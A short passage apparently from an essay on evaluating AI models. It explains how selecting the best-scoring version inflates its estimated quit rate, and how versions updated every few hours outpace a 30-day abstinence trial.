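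Choosing among versions by their test results introduces another error. If ten versions are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 1.3 points, the highest estimate will be about two points too high on average. An operator who releases the version with that estimate needs a new sample from it to estimate its real quit rate.

Frequent updates may make it impossible to test every version, even with enough money. An assistant updated every five hours, as Cursor's agent can be, would go through 144 versions before anyone could confirm 30 days of abstinence. Giving each version its own 400 tests would take 57,600 tests, far more than the 10,000 users could supply. The operator could keep one version unchanged for a random group of users until their results arrive, but by then most other users would be talking to an untested version.
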